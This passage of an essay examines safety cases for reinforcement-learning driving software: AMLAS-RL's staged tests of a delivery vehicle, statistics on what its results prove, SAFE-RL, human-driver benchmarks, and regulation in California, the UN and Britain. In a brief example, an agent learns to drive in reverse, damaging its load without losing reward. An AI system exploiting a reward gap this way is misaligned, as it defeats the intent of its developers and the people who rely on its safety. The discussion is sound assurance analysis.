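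Suppose a company simulates 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and the car waits correctly in all of them. By the 3/r rule, it fails in fewer than one simulated encounter in 1,000. To support the claim about real buses, the company must also argue that the simulated encounters are as varied as real ones, that the simulator reproduces what the car would detect on the road, and that it will release the same software it tested. If any of this is wrong, the claim may be false even though every test result is accurate. A record showing only that the cars stopped would not show that they waited correctly, since many of Waymo's faulty cars also stopped.

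In aviation or nuclear power, engineers usually know how each component should behave, so they split the main claim of a safety case into claims about components and show that each one meets its specification. The case then stays largely valid until the design changes. Lee and colleagues write mostly about generative AI, but their reasons for doubting this approach also apply to a driving policy. Nobody writes a full specification of its behaviour, and its developers find out what it can do by testing it after training.

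Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, considered an even harder case, an RL agent that keeps learning while in use. Evidence about today's program may then not apply tomorrow. They propose arguing that such a system is acceptably safe because:

- it is currently in a safe configuration
- when it learns something and changes its behaviour, the change adds no new hazard
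- if it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state
- it is safe once it reaches that state

They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. The Cruise crash shows why moving to a fail-safe state needs separate evidence.

Waymo trains and tests its driving software before release, so for a fleet like Waymo's, the claim about safe changes applies mainly to software updates. Engineers could make such changes easier to analyse by restricting what the agent can learn. But Bragg and Habli warn that this may prevent the agent from learning the safest behaviour, because the restrictions reflect what people already believe is safe. They suggest letting the agent make its mistakes in simulation, though the simulator may not match the road closely.

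They also raise the possibility of a system updating its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call "highly contentious". An agent that misjudges its own competence would presumably repeat the mistake in its safety case.

### Six stages for one small vehicle

Imrie and colleagues developed a more detailed procedure, AMLAS-RL, by adapting AMLAS, a method of building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with an object detector for a self-driving car. Imrie and colleagues illustrate AMLAS-RL with the simulated delivery vehicle mentioned earlier, which has to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in zones that could damage its load.

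1. Scoping. The team describes the task and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out, on at least 60% of missions. It must spend no more than 20 steps of any mission in the damaging zones, and collide on at most 10% of missions. Staff can recover a stranded vehicle, but recovering a damaged one puts them at risk.

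2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. For an object detector, that might mean a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Here the agent controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements stay the same.

3. Data management. An object detector learns from a fixed set of images, which people can inspect. An RL agent produces its own data by acting, so the developers write a plan for training it and another for testing it. A separate verification team plans further tests, which the developers are not allowed to see.

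4. Model learning. The developers choose the reward function and train the agent. It gains reward for getting closer to its destination and loses 0.1 for each step in a damaging zone and 10 for a collision. If the developers train several agents, they pick the one that does best in their own tests.

5. Verification. The separate team runs its tests, including some in situations it expects to be difficult.

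6. Deployment. Engineers test the agent as part of the complete system and record the sequence of events behind any failure. For example, the agent might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage the load without lowering its reward.

The vehicle got as far as the fifth stage.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
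|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Reached destination in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in damaging zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

(A collision rate of 7.56% can't come from exactly 1,000 missions, so one of those two figures must be slightly wrong.)

The verification team also used 5,000 more missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, which gave results close to those for random starts. But when the team chose a situation where the vehicle was likely to struggle, starting it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the success rate fell below 60% and the average time in the damaging zones rose above 20 steps. Tests with random starts had not revealed this weakness. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the third stage and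 revising the plans.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a drone that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The drone succeeded in 100% of ordinary tests, 90% of tests with a new type of obstacle and 55% of tests in heavy wind. Adding wind to its training raised its success rate in heavy wind to 95%. The paper doesn't report how the retrained drone did in the other tests. Retraining may have made it worse there, so a safety case would need those tests repeated too.

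### How much the vehicle's tests prove

Imrie and colleagues treat the results from random starts as meeting the requirements, but a score of 60.2% does not establish a success rate of at least 60%. With 1,000 missions, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030

or three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true rate of 58% would still score 60% or more about one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, the vehicle would need about 626 successes in 1,000 missions. If its true rate is 60.2%, the team would typically need around 160,000 missions to show that this is above 60%.

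Choosing between several agents makes a lucky pass more likely. If the developers train five agents that each have a true rate of 58%, the chance that at least one passes is about 43%. Fresh tests by a separate team would stop most of these agents, but each would still have about a one-in-five chance of scoring 60% or more in 500 new missions. The developers also learn something about the hidden tests from a failed verification, so the separate team needs new tests for the next attempt.

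The limit of 20 steps in damaging zones applies to every mission, so an average can't show that the vehicle met it. If 74% of missions spent 21 steps in those zones and the rest spent none, the average would still be about 15.5. The team should instead count the missions that exceed 20 steps. If none of the 500 did, the 3/r rule would put the true share of such missions at no more than about 0.6%. The average of 23.48 for starts near the obstacle, however, does prove that some missions broke the limit.

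The evidence on collisions is stronger. The vehicle had 27 collisions in 500 missions, and a vehicle with a true collision rate of 10% would almost never have so few. Near the obstacle, it had 19 in 250. A vehicle with a true rate of 10% would have that few about one time in eight, so the requirement remains unproven there.

Similarly, a vehicle that just met the 60% requirement would succeed in 57.6% or fewer of 250 missions about a quarter of the time, so the tests near the obstacle don't prove that the tested vehicle fails the requirement. But a safety case is supposed to show that the vehicle is safe enough, so this doubt should count against release.

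### Cases written to persuade

People who write a safety case usually want to release the product, and may look mainly for evidence that supports their claims. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, repeat this criticism from earlier work by Johnson and Leveson. Their alternative, SAFE-RL, replaces claims with 17 questions about readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Developers have to support each answer with evidence or a justification.

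Three RL specialists tried it on their own projects, two with small drones and one with ground vehicles. One of the questions is whether the system can detect situations outside its training. A drone specialist replied, "I don't have a complete answer for this", and assumed that the drone would already have some way of detecting anomalies. This admission is useful and might never have appeared in a document written to defend a claim. But another specialist could answer "yes" and describe a detector without showing how often it warns in time. In the robot-arm experiments by Haider and colleagues, the best detector on average missed more than a third of the dangerous trials.

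UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case, but it lists topics the case should cover and calls for an independent assessment. Like SAFE-RL, it does not set a maximum crash rate. AMLAS-RL makes developers state numerical requirements before training but leaves the choice of numbers to them.

A 2023 paper from Waymo describes a safety case intended to show the absence of unreasonable risk, and another from 2025 proposes criteria for approving new software releases. The papers explain how Waymo decides whether to approve a release, but outsiders would need that release's test results to judge whether it should have passed. For example, the August 2025 release passed Waymo's checks, but cars running it then drove past stopped school buses.

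Defenders of safety cases can reply that any report on a product may be biased, and that a safety case at least exposes its reasoning to reviewers. This helps only if reviewers read closely. For example, the AMLAS-RL paper contains a slip that a reviewer should catch. Its mathematical model swaps the codes for "reached the destination" and "collided" between two formulas. Taken literally, this means a vehicle would have to collide on at least 60% of missions to meet the requirements. The published results make sense only with the correct codes, so the slip is probably just in the text, but the same mistake in a program could lead to a dangerous vehicle being approved.

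### Safer than which driver?

Someone must also decide how safe is safe enough. In 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, set out three possible standards for self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists them:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
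- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

A "safer than average" standard can be checked against crash records, and a fleet that meets it should reduce the total number of crashes. But the average driver is a low standard, and, as Philip Koopman has objected, the total can fall while the risk rises for some people. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would seriously injure 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while a self-driving fleet would seriously injure 50 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. The total falls by a third, from 120 to 80, but pedestrians face a 50% higher risk without having agreed to it.

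Waymo's record doesn't fit this example, because injury crashes involving pedestrians have fallen too. A regulator still has to allow for fleets with different results, so one of the British government's ten draft safety principles is that self-driving cars should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport proposes using that level as the minimum. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the same standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard and that demanding one could delay the safety benefits. Delay would lead to more deaths only if the cars kept off the road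 were safer than the drivers they would have replaced, which has to be shown for each company.

The department also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to provide the data needed, and crash statistics are available only after cars are on the road. The department wants to judge behaviour instead, such as whether a car anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

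Assessors can check behaviour before release, which is an advantage. But the department assumes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers in these assessments will be as safe as such drivers on the road. Rodney Brooks warned about inferring competence from performance in this way. Assessors would need to test an RL policy in many more situations than a driving examiner uses, including some chosen to expose the policy's particular weaknesses.

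### What regulators ask for

By December 2026, California had detailed rules in force, while important parts of the international and British rules were still drafts.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Safety case and test miles | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
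| US federal government | Binding vehicle standards, voluntary guidance on driving software | The manufacturer's own certification | The manufacturer, though NHTSA can investigate and order recalls |
| United Nations Regulation 185 | Draft | Safety case, credible tests and an audited system for managing safety | A national approval authority |
| Great Britain | Act passed in 2024, safety principles in draft | Simulation, track and road tests | The Secretary of State for Transport |

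California requires a company to test driverless cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before running them commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy lorries need ten times as many miles.

These distances can reveal common faults but provide little evidence about crash rates. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, a car would have a 67% chance of completing 100,000 miles without such a crash. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a 30% chance, even if the safety driver never stepped in.

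The safety case therefore matters more than the mileage. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the official text of the rules, requires the company to describe a safety case that covers hardware and software faults, the limits of the intended functions, cybersecurity, operations and "artificial intelligence safety". The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. The DMV approves an application only if the company's testing satisfies it that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that term, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out.

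According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, AI safety has its own heading because machine learning brings risks that other software does not. But the state doesn't prescribe a standard for AI safety, so a company could use a procedure as thorough as AMLAS-RL or a much weaker one, as long as the DMV accepted that it followed relevant standards and good practice.

Companies also have to explain how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to submit all of it because it may be too long and technical. This makes review practical, but a summary might include an average of 15.51 steps and omit the number of missions that exceeded 20 steps. The DMV can ask for more information, but its reviewers have to know what to ask for.

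After release, California's officials can also limit a fleet's size, area, hours or road types. They can do so immediately if they find an "imminent hazard", the term they used when they barred Waymo from freeways. Companies no longer have to report every time a test driver turns off the self-driving mode, because the DMV found that those reports gave little useful information about safety. It now collects data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars instead.

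The federal government does not approve driving software before release. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them, and Covington says they tend to describe the product in general terms. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which helps it find defects once the cars are in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the agency began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks, and comments are open until July 2027.

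The United Nations rules emphasize the safety case more. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but don't set fixed test procedures. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible (UN News, 2026).

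Proposed guidance on these rules would let manufacturers choose how to represent the competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of required behaviours or both, and would have to explain their choice. This flexibility suits different designs, but if two manufacturers met the standard by different measures, a reviewer could not easily tell which car was safer.

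The international forum for vehicle rules approved Regulation 185 in June, but it was not yet in force in December. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect in all of them except those that object or choose not to apply it. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

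Britain intends to follow the same standard. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, its consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects to complete the wider rules in the second half of 2027. The principles concern what a car does, so they apply equally to learned and hand-written software. The Department for Transport considered adding a principle on whether people can explain the car's decisions, but decided to cover this elsewhere in the rules. After release, the Secretary of State will have to report every year on how safely the cars drive.

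China has used pilot programmes. In November 2023, four ministries invited manufacturers and fleet operators to apply jointly for permission to use Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on designated roads, after testing and a safety assessment.

### When the software changes

An approval is based on evidence about one version of the software, and the company may replace that version within weeks. The California DMV lists seven changes for which a company must amend its permit:

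- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

A change to any of the seven items requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 miles of testing. New driving software is not one of the items, so a company can retrain its whole driving policy without a new approval if none of the seven changes, even though retraining can alter how the car behaves everywhere. The company does need a new approval to run its taxis for one more hour each night, which may change little except the traffic and the light.

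Under UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must assess whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. Their assessment may depend on how well they can compare the old and new driving policies. China's industry ministry was stricter in its 2021 guidance, which barred manufacturers from adding or changing automated driving functions through online updates without approval.

Requiring approval for every update could delay repairs, but a rule that let every update through quickly would also let through new faults and failed repairs. The DMV has 30 business days, or about six weeks, just to decide whether an application is complete. Waymo installed its first school-bus correction in less than two weeks, so a six-week wait would have kept the faulty software on the road longer. However, an earlier update had caused the problem, and the correction did not fully solve it.

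A regulator could instead keep a set of simulated scenarios hidden from developers, much as the verification team does in AMLAS-RL, and test each new release on them before it reaches the fleet. This might take hours rather than weeks. For an urgent repair, the company could restrict the cars' operation during the tests. The regulator would have to check that the simulator matched real road conditions and replace scenarios as companies learned what was in them.
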